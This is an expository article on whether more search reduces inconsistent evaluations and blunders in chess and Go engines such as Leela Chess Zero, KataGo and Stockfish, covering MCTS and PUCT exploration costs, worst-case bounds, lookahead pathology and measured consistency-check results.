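# Whether More Search Removes Inconsistencies in Game Engines

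## What are search and inconsistency in a game engine?

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go, or analyses positions from it. The best engines are far stronger than any human, yet they still evaluate positions inconsistently and blunder. An engine may give a chess position and its mirror image different values, although the rules make the two equally good. It may also make a losing mistake that an amateur would avoid.

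Game engines choose moves by combining a quick judgement of positions with a search through possible continuations, so the obvious way to reduce inconsistencies is to search more. How well that works seems to depend on the kind of failure. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave the chess engine Leela Chess Zero more search and found fewer contradictions, though the number fell slowly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that loses to amateur Go players but won most of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go engine, even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The question matters outside games too, because developers of language models also use extra computation when a model answers, hoping to reduce mistakes.

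### The evaluator and the search

The evaluator is the part of an engine that judges a position without looking ahead. In AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela and KataGo follow, it is a deep neural network with two outputs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) defines these as a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), which estimates the expected result, and a probability for each possible move. The probabilities are called the policy prior, and they represent the network's preference among moves before any search.

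Stockfish, the best-known engine of an older tradition, long evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features chosen by human experts, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Version 12 introduced a type of neural network called NNUE, which Sadmine et al. (2023) describe as simple and shallow compared with AlphaZero's. It is less accurate but very fast.

The search applies the rules of the game exactly, so it makes no mistakes about which moves are legal or whether a position is checkmate. If it could follow every line to the end of the game, it would play perfectly without an evaluator. But Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, so a real search has to stop far short of that and rely on the evaluator to judge the positions where it stops.

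The two main kinds of search each turn many judgements into one value and one move, as this invented example shows. A player can choose A, B or C, and the opponent has two replies to each. All values are from the first player's point of view.

| Move | Policy prior | Value after reply 1 | Value after reply 2 | Minimax value | Visits (of 100) | Average over visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 70 | +0.33 |
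| B | 0.60 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 | 20 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 10 | +0.12 |

Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses in a refined form, assumes best play by both sides. The opponent would answer B with the reply that leads to −0.6, so B is worth −0.6, not +0.8. By the same reasoning, A is worth +0.3 and C is worth +0.1, so the engine plays A and reports +0.3. Choosing the best move against the opponent's best reply is called minimax.

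Alpha-beta reaches the minimax answer with less work. Once A guarantees +0.3, a single reply to B at −0.6 is enough to reject B, and a single reply to C at +0.1 is enough to reject C. The search examines four positions instead of six. If it had looked at the +0.8 reply to B first, it would have needed five, which is why these engines put so much effort into trying the best moves early. Stockfish also takes some risk by dropping or shortening lines that look poor, without proof that they are.

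Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo use, grows its tree one position at a time. Each visit starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, using a formula that favours moves with a good average so far or with a high prior and few visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the average of every move along the path.

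In the example, B has the highest prior and receives most of the early visits. Once the tree includes the damaging reply, most later visits to B go through it, because the search also picks good moves for the opponent. B's average falls, and the visits shift to A. Suppose B receives 20 visits, of which one evaluates the position right after B at +0.5, three pass through the weak reply, and sixteen pass through the damaging one. If deeper positions have the same value as the reply that led to them, B's average is about −0.34. The engine normally plays the move with the most visits, which is again A. The engine's value for A, +0.33, is slightly above the minimax value because a few visits went to a reply that a good opponent would not choose.

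Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits a neural evaluator because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large part of the tree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error up to the top. That is plausible for errors that point in different directions. But averaging does not remove a systematic error, which recurs across related positions because of a shared cause, since the average of numbers that are all too high is also too high.

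### What nodes, visits and depth count

A node is a position that a search examines. A visit, or playout, is one pass down the tree in MCTS and usually adds one node. Writers on Leela tend to count nodes, while writers on KataGo tend to count visits. Either number is a fair measure of search effort within one engine.

Node counts are a poor way to compare search across different engines. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero won their match without losing a game. Fluri and colleagues adjusted Stockfish's node count until it scored about half the points against Leela searching 400 nodes. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with its neural network and about 4.1 million with its older handcrafted evaluator, although another passage in the same appendix gives 1.4 million for the handcrafted version.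 A 400-node search is therefore substantial for Leela but very small for Stockfish.

Depth is the number of plies an engine looks ahead, a ply being one move by one player. In a plain minimax search, depth 9 means that the engine has examined every line of nine plies and will find any checkmate in five moves. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the practical limit of such a search is depth 8 or perhaps 10. Stockfish reaches depth 50 by discarding most of the search tree. At that depth, version 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available at each ply. This comes to some 640 million nodes over 50 plies, compared with about 10^74 at 30 moves per ply. As a result, according to the FAQ, Stockfish can miss short checkmates that a plain search would find at a much lower depth.

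Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, defines depth as a counter of search rounds with "no simple connection" to the depth actually searched. A result at "depth 20" is specific to one engine and, strictly speaking, to one version of it.

### The rules that matter

Chess is almost symmetric, except that pawns only move forward and castling, a joint move of king and rook, works differently on the two sides of the board. In a position without pawns or castling rights, the result of best play stays the same if the board is rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflected across either middle line or either diagonal. A different symmetry applies to positions with pawns. If White and Black swap set-ups, flip the board so that the pawns still advance the right way, and pass the turn to the other side, the player to move has exactly the prospects that the opponent had before the swap.

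In Go, every position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. Two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to the chain are its liberties. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the whole chain, so one move can remove many stones from the board. Sometimes a chain closes into a ring, which the literature on Go engines calls a cyclic group. Many engines badly misjudge the danger to such a ring.

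A Go player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Engine matches usually score the board automatically, with few or no dead stones removed, so an engine that passes too early can lose a game that a human referee would have awarded to it.

### Three kinds of failure

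An inconsistency is a pair of outputs that cannot both be right. Software testers look for such pairs when they have no practical way to check a single output, a practice called metamorphic testing, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that researchers have applied it to chess engines. In Fluri and colleagues' general form, if some inputs are related by P, and P implies that the true answers are related by Q, then at least one of a model's outputs is wrong if they violate Q. Their four chess checks compare an engine's values across board symmetries, swapped colours, forced moves and the engine's own recommended moves.

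If an engine values a chess position without pawns or castling rights at +0.6 and its mirror image at −0.1, at least one output is wrong, because the rules guarantee that both positions have the same true value, y. The distances from +0.6 to y and from −0.1 to y must add up to at least 0.7, so at least one output is off by 0.35 or more, whatever y is. This holds whether y is the result of perfect play or the expected score between two equal players, since a reflection changes neither. The check cannot identify which output is wrong, and both may be.

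An engine can be consistent and still be wrong. One that gave every position the value 0 would pass every symmetry check but be useless. When KataGo prepares the policy prior for the current position, it averages its network's outputs over rotated and reflected copies of the board. An engine that averaged its values over all eight orientations in this way would be consistent across them by construction, but if its network overrated a ring of stones in every orientation, the average would overrate it too. Fluri and colleagues likewise warn of their own method that a test that finds no bugs does not show that there are none.

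Measuring error against a known answer is a stricter test, but it is possible only where someone has worked out perfect play. For chess endgames with up to seven pieces, researchers have computed tablebases, databases that hold the exact result of every position. Some Go endgames split into independent parts that an exact solver can handle. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, count a move as a mistake only if it changes the true result, for instance from a win to a draw, so a slow win is not a mistake.

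They also give simple evidence that strong engines err outside these endgames. When an engine plays itself, Black wins some games and White wins others. Under perfect play, either the same side would win every time or every game would be a draw. The engine must therefore be making mistakes, though these results don't show which moves are wrong.

An exploit is a way of playing that reliably draws a stronger engine into losing mistakes. Wang and colleagues train a program, which they call the adversary, to exploit an engine, which they call the victim. To avoid counting a better Go player as an exploit, they looked for a circle of results in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Their adversaries fit this pattern, since human amateurs beat them.

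One kind of failure can occur without the others. An engine may value two mirrored boards differently and still choose the right move on both. A mistake in a rare endgame does no harm if the endgame never arises. For an exploit to work, the adversary has to steer the game to a position the victim misjudges, while the victim chooses its own moves, and the error has to lose the victim the game. A symmetry check may miss an exploit if the victim makes the same error in every orientation.

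### Average rate and worst case

We can judge whether more search helps by whether failures become rarer over a fixed collection of positions, such as those from master games, or by whether search removes the worst failures that an opponent can find and bring about. An engine can improve greatly by the first measure and hardly at all by the second.

Suppose that an engine makes a game-losing misjudgement in one position in 1,000 with a small search and in one in 100,000 with a large one. If such positions turned up at random, the chance of meeting at least one in a game of 200 positions would fall from about 18% to 0.2%. The large search would then be reliable enough for most users, but an opponent who knew how to steer the game into one of the remaining positions would win every time, whichever search the engine used.

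Even without an opponent, the measured rate of inconsistencies depends on how the tester picks positions. Fluri and colleagues compared random pawnless chess positions with positions that a genetic algorithm had optimized to produce inconsistent evaluations from Leela. At the same search budget, the optimized positions contained up to nine times as many large inconsistencies. The worst failures can also occur in positions that people find easy. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes several later attacks on KataGo that use cyclic groups, all in shapes that a human can easily handle correctly.

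The two questions also call for different evidence. We can estimate an average rate by counting inconsistencies in a sample of positions, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. The worst case is measured by an engine's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against it than against perfect play. Nobody can compute that opponent in a game the size of Go. As Wang and colleagues note, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. A win by the adversary proves that the engine has a weakness, but a loss doesn't prove that the engine is sound, because the adversary may have needed more training.

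## How does search correct a wrong evaluation, and when does it fail?

When the evaluator overrates a move, a search can correct the error by evaluating the positions that follow and letting their values outweigh the first estimate. In MCTS the correction is gradual because the engine averages these values. The engine also chooses which move to visit at each step, and its selection rule determines how soon it examines a move to which the network gives almost no probability. For some moves, no practical number of visits is enough.

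### One pass through the tree

Each pass starts at the current position, the root of the tree. The engine computes a score for every legal move and follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value, for the player to move, of the positions that earlier passes evaluated after this move.
- P is the move's policy prior.
- N is the number of visits the search has already made from this position, over all moves.
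- n is the number of those visits that went to this move.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

Engine programmers call this rule PUCT, short for "predictor" plus "upper confidence bounds for trees". The rule's second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves, because N rises and n does not.

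After the first move, the engine applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network returns a value v and a prior for each legal move. If the game is over, the engine uses the exact result as v instead. It then goes back up to the root, reversing the sign of v at every ply, and updates each move's average value Q along the path to Q + (v − Q)/n, where n is the move's visit count, including the new visit.

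A move without visits has no average value, so the engine needs a default. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) scores such a move as a loss, −1. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo starts from the position's average value and subtracts an amount that grows with the total prior probability of the moves already tried.

### How a refutation reaches the root

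Suppose one of White's moves has an average of +0.5 after 100 visits, and the search then finds a reply by Black that is worth −0.8 to White. If every later visit to the move goes through that reply, the average after k more visits is (50 − 0.8k)/(100 + k). It falls below +0.3 after 19 visits and below zero after 63. If White has another move worth +0.3, the search soon switches to it. If the search had found the reply only after 10,000 visits, the average would have taken about 1,800 more visits to fall to +0.3, because it would have included many more of the old, mistaken values.

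A refutation deeper in the tree takes longer to affect the evaluation at the root. Suppose Black's decisive move comes six plies down. The search first has to shift visits to it from Black's other moves in that position. As the average there turns against White, the search tries White's alternatives one ply earlier. If one of them is sound, White can avoid the refutation and little changes higher up. The low value reaches the root only if White has no good alternative anywhere along the line. The delay is partly useful because the search needs these checks to distinguish a refuted move from a good move with one bad continuation.

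Haque and colleagues describe two chess endgames in which Leela needs very different amounts of search to correct its network's choice. In the first, the network ranks a queen move that only draws above the winning move, but the winning move's value is already much higher one move ahead, and the search corrects the choice almost at once. In the second, the network ranks a king move that draws above two that win, and Leela needs 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move.

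### What a neglected move costs

In these cases the search does examine the right move. Now suppose that the right move has a prior of only 0.001, that a bad move looks 0.9 better on the scale from −1 to +1, and that c is 1.5. Almost all visits go to the bad move, so its own bonus is close to zero. The search first tries the right move when the bonus makes up the gap:

1.5 × 0.001 × √N = 0.9, so N = (0.9/0.0015)² = 600² = 360,000 visits.

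The prior enters as a square, so a prior ten times smaller costs a hundred times more.

If the network gives the right move a fair value once the search has tried it, visits shift towards that move and the engine avoids the blunder. If the network still underrates the move, the search rarely returns to it. The move gets its nth visit when the root has N = (600n)² visits, so the second comes at 1.44 million root visits and the tenth at 36 million.

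The number of visits becomes prohibitive when the right move works only because of a second surprising move later. If that second move also has a prior of 0.001 and a gap of 0.9, the search needs 360,000 visits inside the neglected branch to try it once. Sending that many visits there takes (600 × 360,000)², or about 5 × 10^16, visits at the root. Czech and colleagues' computer evaluated about 17,000 positions per second, so at one evaluation per visit it would need roughly 90,000 years.

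| What the search has to find | Visits at the root | Time at 17,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| One move with prior 0.001 | 360,000 | 21 seconds |
| One move with prior 0.0001 | 36 million | 35 minutes |
| Two moves with prior 0.001, one inside the other's branch | about 5 × 10^16 | about 87,000 years |

Correct moves do sometimes get priors this low. KataGo's documentation of its methods shows three Go positions in which an older network gave the correct move priors of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. With the same gap and the same c, the search would first try those moves after about 300,000, 4 million and 56 million visits.

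The calculation assumes a fixed gap and ignores all other moves. In the two-move case, it also assumes that the search immediately finds the opponent's reply in between, and that the branch keeps looking bad until the search finds the second move. The size of the gap matters as much as the prior. If the right move looked only 0.2 worse, the search would try it after about 18,000 visits, and the two-move case would take about 6 trillion. KataGo's milder default for unvisited moves therefore helps, at least until the network has evaluated the move and underrated it.

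### How engines reduce the cost

One remedy is to let c grow. In Czech and colleagues' engine, c starts at 2.5 and rises with the logarithm of the visit count. With those settings, the first move in the example would get its first visit after about 55,000 visits instead of 360,000. They also flatten the priors throughout the tree, which raises the smallest ones. This is effective because the number of visits needed is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, so tripling a prior of 0.001 divides that number by nine.

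Even so, they report that PUCT often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when its first evaluations were misleading. They therefore add some randomness: about one pass in a hundred leaves the best known line, usually near the root, and tries the unvisited move with the highest prior. The engine doesn't add the resulting value to the averages above that point, so trying a poor move doesn't distort them. This guarantees that moves near the root are first evaluated early, but it helps less when the network still evaluates a move wrongly after that.

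Their engine also keeps track of exact results. If a player can move to a position that is proven lost for the opponent, the engine marks the current position as won. If all moves lead to proven wins for the opponent, it marks the position as lost and stops visiting it. This way, a proven refutation takes effect at once, without having to outweigh thousands of old values. Visit counts build up slowly, so a move whose value has just collapsed may still have the most visits. When making its final choice, the engine therefore gives extra weight to the runner-up if its average is now higher.

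With five seconds per move, the random exploration added about 100 Elo points in crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. A 100-point lead on the Elo rating scale corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. The largest single gain, about 110 points, came from merging positions that different move orders reach, so that a correction found through one order also applies to the others. All the changes together added about 310 points in crazyhouse but only 69 in chess. These gains measure average playing strength, so they don't show how many blind spots remain.

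KataGo instead raises the exploration constant c where the values in a subtree vary widely and lowers it where they are stable. It also uses a second policy, trained mainly on positions where the player to move did surprisingly well, to suggest tactics that the ordinary policy would miss. That policy added roughly 40 to 90 Elo. Adjusting c makes sense in unsettled positions, but if the network is wrong in the same way throughout a subtree, the values there vary little, so the engine lowers c even though it needs to explore more.

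### What the theory guarantees

PUCT descends from UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* in 2006. UCT has no policy prior and chooses the move with the highest Q + c · √(ln N / n). This formula comes from the study of "bandit" problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while losing as little as possible on the others.

Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that UCT is consistent, meaning that with enough visits it settles on the best move. The logarithm in its exploration bonus keeps growing, so the search never abandons a move for good. Near the end of the game the results are exact, so the search eventually prefers the right moves there. The averages one ply higher then approach their true values, and the argument repeats up to the root. Coquelin and Munos (2007) explain in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that after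 some initial period, most visits go to the best branch.

The proof had a gap because the bandit formula assumes that each machine pays out from a fixed distribution, whereas a move's average in a tree drifts as the search shifts to different moves further down. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call the original proof incomplete and prove the result for a bonus that grows as a power of N instead of logarithmically. PUCT's √N is of this general kind. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a 2025 extension to problems in which moves have random outcomes, which isn't needed for chess or Go.

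PUCT began as a heuristic. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) points out that PUCT's bonus differs from the bandit formula, and that researchers only later justified it as a way to improve the policy without moving too far from the prior. Under PUCT, a move with a prior of exactly zero never gets a bonus, so the search may never try it.

Under the guarantee, a large enough search corrects the errors of a game engine's evaluator, however bad, because it reaches the ends of the game. The guarantee's practical value depends on how long that takes.

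Coquelin and Munos constructed a case in which search takes extremely long to find the best line. The player makes up to D choices in a row, each between stopping and going on. Stopping at the first choice pays 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second pays 1 − 2/D, and so on down to zero at the last. Going on every time pays 1. The best line therefore looks worse at each step until the end, like a long sacrifice that finally wins. Every reward is exact, so the search is misled only because it has not yet reached the reward of 1, not because of an evaluation error.

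Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the 2007 proof and extended it to the PUCT rule. Let m be the number of visits to one position on the best line and M the number to the position before it. Going on looks at least 1/D worse than stopping, so the exploration bonus has to cover that difference, and it follows that

M ≥ (m / (cD))²,

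where c now stands for the constant multiplied by the prior, which they set to one half for both choices. This is the same squaring as in the two-move example, repeated at every level. The resulting lower bound is 2 raised to the power 2^k, with k = D − 1 − 2·log₂(cD), rounded down. For D = 20 and c = 2 this comes to 2^256, or about 10^77 visits. (The paper prints 2^2048, apparently because the calculation used natural logarithms.) A search that simply tried every sequence of 20 choices would need about a million. UCT's logarithmic bonus does even worse, with a bound that is a tower of exponentials.

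Coquelin and Munos attributed the delay to a search that is too "optimistic" about the moves it currently rates highest and explores too little. They proposed a larger exploration bonus near the root, which reduces the worst case to exponential in the depth. But the search then divides its visits almost evenly between the moves for a very long time, even when one is obviously better. A Go engine that did this would lose the selectivity that makes it strong.

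The bound applies to one artificial tree, and engines that avoid revisiting finished games are not subject to its simplest version. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) also rightly argues that worst-case results cannot explain why UCT plays Go well with a modest number of visits. Most positions are easier to search than that tree, because good lines usually show some sign of being good before their last move. The bound does, however, rule out any general guarantee that a practical increase in search will correct an error that arises in practice.

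### Traps in chess

A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary chess games. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a search trap as a position in which a player has just made a move that gives the opponent a short forced win. The trap's level measures the length of that win, and a minimax search of k + 1 plies always detects a level-k trap.

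Researchers checked positions at several points in 200 grandmaster chess games and 200 partly random ones, looking for traps that the player to move could fall into. After 47 plies, the player could move into a shallow trap in about 12% of the grandmaster positions and up to 15% of the others. Such traps are unlikely in Go, where territory across the board decides the game and play rarely ends abruptly.

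They then gave UCT about as many nodes as minimax needed to find each trap. A move into a trap is a forced loss, so its true value is −1, but UCT's estimates were far from that.

| Level of trap | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT still ranked the trap move below its top-ranked move each time, but by level 5 the difference was tiny. To check whether UCT had merely visited the trap too rarely, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap. With up to ten times the nodes minimax needed, the value of the level-3 trap soon fell to −1. For levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs did find the level-7 win after about five times minimax's effort. The search misdirected its effort, spending nearly 95% of its time in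 the level-7 trap on positions more than seven plies deep.

A forced win may depend on one good move among thirty, followed by another. That one line is enough to change a minimax evaluation, whereas an average also includes all the harmless lines. Modern engines are better protected than the UCT in this experiment, which had no policy, because a trained policy often gives the winning reply a high prior. If the network also gives that reply a low prior, the search can correct the evaluation only through the slow process described above.

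### When deeper search makes decisions worse

So far, more search has been slow to help, and it can also do harm. Around 1980, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which a deeper minimax search chose worse moves, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

Searching deeper can increase the error rate. For example, suppose a game has no draws and every position has two moves, exactly one of which keeps the win if the position is won. Suppose also that the evaluator misjudges 10% of positions, independently of one another. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A one-ply search mistakes the lost position for a win if the evaluator misjudges either of these positions, so the error rate is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In a won position, the search is wrong if the evaluator misjudges the winning move and judges the other correctly, so the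 error rate is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Repeating the calculation gives an error rate of about 17% at two plies, 27% at four and 36% at six.

Deeper search increases the error rate here because the evaluator's errors are independent of one another. A single misjudged position can reverse the evaluation of the position above it, and each extra ply doubles the number of positions that might be misjudged. If the evaluator instead misjudged all the positions in a region together, the extra positions would add no new chances of error, and the error rate would stay near 10% however deep the search went.

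How well search corrects errors also depends on whether neighbouring positions have similar true values. In the artificial games, each final position's value is independent of its neighbours' values, so a won position may have only one winning move. In real games, neighbouring positions tend to be alike. If both moves won in every won position, the same evaluator, with its 10% error rate, would be wrong less than 1% of the time after four plies, because the search would miss a win only if it misjudged both moves.

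*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews the later work on this puzzle. In two models, correlation between neighbouring positions was enough on its own to remove lookahead pathology from minimax. In 2010 Nau and colleagues concluded that the pathology is strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluator that gives only a few distinct values. They found it uncommon in real games, but it did occur in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

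Nguyen and Ramanujan then tested whether it also occurs in MCTS. They generated games in which every position is a win or a loss, with an adjustable "critical rate", the chance that a move other than the designated best one turns a win into a loss. For each setting they ran UCT on 500 games, with 10 to 100,000 visits, and recorded how often it chose a correct move. At a critical rate of 1, more visits led to worse choices regardless of the evaluator, the number of moves or the exploration constant. At 0.9 the effect appeared mainly with many moves and strong exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

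They also proved that deeper search can obscure the right move even with a perfect evaluator, because the search averages the values of the positions it reaches. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, where one move at the root is right and the other is wrong. Two plies down, all the positions after the right move are wins for the player, compared with half of those after the wrong move. Four plies down, the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and six plies down they are about 69% and 66%. If the search explores both branches evenly, each new layer brings the two averages closer together, so a difference that was obvious near the root becomes hard to detect.

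The proof requires far more exploration than any engine uses. For 100 visits, the exploration constant must be at least about 330, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 for chess. But the experiments found the effect at much lower values than the proof requires. PUCT engines are partly protected because the share of visits that goes to inferior moves shrinks as the search grows, and the average approaches the value of best play. More exploration makes a search less likely to neglect moves, but these results show that engines can't increase it without limit.

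It is unclear how much of this carries over to chess. Using Stockfish to evaluate positions, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a critical rate above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled. But they counted only whether the evaluation was above or below zero. In a level position, a best move at +0.1 and ten others at −0.1 would give a critical rate of 1, even if all eleven moves led to a draw. So the estimate is probably too high. They also leave open whether the pathology appears in MCTS on real games.

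### Errors that cancel and errors that persist

Whether the evaluator's errors are independent affects averaging in the opposite way to minimax. Suppose that the error at each leaf, the position where a pass ends, has a standard deviation of s, and that the errors at any two leaves have a correlation of r. The average over n leaves then has an error with standard deviation

s · √(r + (1 − r)/n).

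If s = 0.3 and the errors are independent (r = 0), the error of the average falls to 0.03 after 100 leaves and 0.003 after 10,000. If r = 0.25, the error is about 0.15 after either number of leaves, because averaging cancels only the independent part. The same limit applies to majority voting among a language model's answers.

Search favors positions with high values rather than sampling leaves at random, so a position that the network overrates attracts visits. If the error is particular to that position, the search soon corrects it, because the next few visits evaluate the positions that follow and find them worse. If the network overrates those positions for the same reason, further visits seem to confirm the first evaluation. Go networks make this kind of error when they misjudge cyclic groups. The search starts to correct such an error only when it reaches positions where the cause is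 gone, for instance because the endangered stones have been captured.

A shared error can make a search fail even when it neglects no move. Haque and colleagues describe a Go endgame with one winning move, to which KataGo's policy gives a prior of 10%. By the earlier formula, such a move gets its first visit after a few dozen other visits, even if it looks 0.9 worse. Yet with up to 200,000 nodes, the search never chooses it and keeps switching between three losing moves. KataGo estimates the chance of winning at 30% to 34%, but the true figure is 100%. The search tree includes the winning move, but the search cannot distinguish it from the losing ones, so the fault must lie in the values it finds after that move.

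When search goes deep enough in one branch to expose an error, KataGo can use the result to improve its evaluation of other branches. This helps because a local sequence of moves can appear in many branches, and the network may overrate it each time. KataGo groups positions by the last two moves and the 5-by-5 pattern of stones around the latest one. For each group, it measures how far the network's values differ from the averages produced by deeper search, and it subtracts 35% of that difference from the network's value wherever the pattern appears. KataGo's developers measured a gain of 30 to 60 Elo, which suggests that repeated errors are common in ordinary Go positions.

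The method learns from the difference between a position's value and the values of positions below it in the search tree. If the network makes the same error in both, the measured difference is zero, so the engine makes no correction.

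## Do Leela Chess Zero's inconsistencies shrink with more nodes?

When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero more nodes, its inconsistencies became rarer at a fairly steady rate, so we can estimate how many nodes it would take to reduce them further. But the estimate comes from only one of their four checks, in which the two searches repeat much of the same work. More nodes helped less in a check where the searches share no work.

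### What the four checks compare

Each check compares Leela's values for positions that should be worth the same:

- Forced move: the position before and after the only legal move.
- Recommended move: the position before and after the move that Leela considers best.
- Position mirroring: a position and its copy with White's and Black's set-ups swapped.
- Board transformation: a position without pawns or castling rights and its rotated or reflected copies.

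Leela evaluates a position from the point of view of the player to move, so in the first two checks its evaluation should change sign after the move but stay the same size. On the scale from −1 to +1, a gap of 1 is the difference between a draw and a win, and a gap of 0.25 is a difference of 12.5 percentage points in expected score.

For the first three checks, the researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Master games rarely contain pawnless positions with many pieces, so for the fourth check they generated 200,000 such positions at random, with the same four pieces on each side. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference. Leela searched 400 nodes by default. It ran on a single thread and evaluated one position at a time, which made the results almost perfectly repeatable but slowed the engine.

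| Check (400 nodes) | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Most gaps are small, but the rare large ones can be drastic. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

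Some small gaps in the recommended-move check are not errors, because even a sound estimate of the expected result drifts a little as the game goes on and less remains uncertain. Fluri and colleagues estimate this drift at around 1/N with N plies left, or about 0.01 with 80 plies left, and don't count it as a failure.

The rate for mirroring is very low because the network receives almost the same input after White and Black swap set-ups. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) explains that Leela turns the board before passing it to the network, so that the player to move is always on the same side. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes the same arrangement in Leela's classic input format. The low rate therefore reflects how the programmers encoded the board and is weak evidence that Leela judges positions well.

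### The effect of more nodes

The researchers varied the number of nodes for the recommended-move check:

| Nodes | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
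| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Every increase in nodes reduced the rate of gaps above 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first 100 nodes had the largest effect on serious contradictions, cutting gaps above 0.25 from 11.2% of positions to 0.5%. From 400 to 3,200 nodes, an eightfold increase, the rates fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

Fluri and colleagues observe that the results form nearly straight lines when both the number of nodes and the number of failures are on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means that each doubling of the nodes divides the failure rate by the same factor. The slope between 100 and 3,200 nodes, a 32-fold increase, is

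- for gaps above 0.05: ln(6.5/31.5) / ln(32) ≈ −0.46
- for gaps above 0.25: ln(0.03/0.5) / ln(32) ≈ −0.81

With a slope of −s, reducing the rate tenfold takes 10^(1/s) times as many nodes, which is about 160 times as many for gaps above 0.05 and 17 times as many for gaps above 0.25. Starting from 3,200 nodes, the engine would need roughly 500,000 nodes for gaps above 0.05 and 54,000 for gaps above 0.25.

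These figures are calculated from rounded percentages and are not results that the researchers reported. Rounding alone means the factor of 17 could be anywhere from about 13 to 23. The line for small gaps also gets steeper, with a slope of about −0.35 up to 400 nodes and −0.53 after that. If the steeper slope continued, a tenfold reduction would take about 80 times as many nodes instead of 160. Nobody has measured whether either trend continues beyond 3,200 nodes.

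*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess engine, trained in two and a half days, that searches 100,000 nodes in an estimated five seconds or less. At that speed, 500,000 nodes would take about 25 seconds, which is practical for one important move but not for hundreds of thousands of test positions. Braun's network is small, and a larger one would be slower.

The gaps themselves also shrink with more nodes. The gap that 0.5% of positions exceeded fell from 0.25 at 100 nodes to 0.1 at 3,200, and the gap that 0.03% exceeded fell from 0.75 to 0.25. So 32 times as many nodes made the large gaps about two and a half to three times smaller, and a similar comparison for the small ones gives a factor of about two. If Leela's network made independent errors and the search simply averaged them, the gaps would shrink by a factor of about 5.7, the square root of 32. Errors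 shared by related positions would explain the smaller reduction, although a tree search isn't a simple average, and other features of it may contribute.

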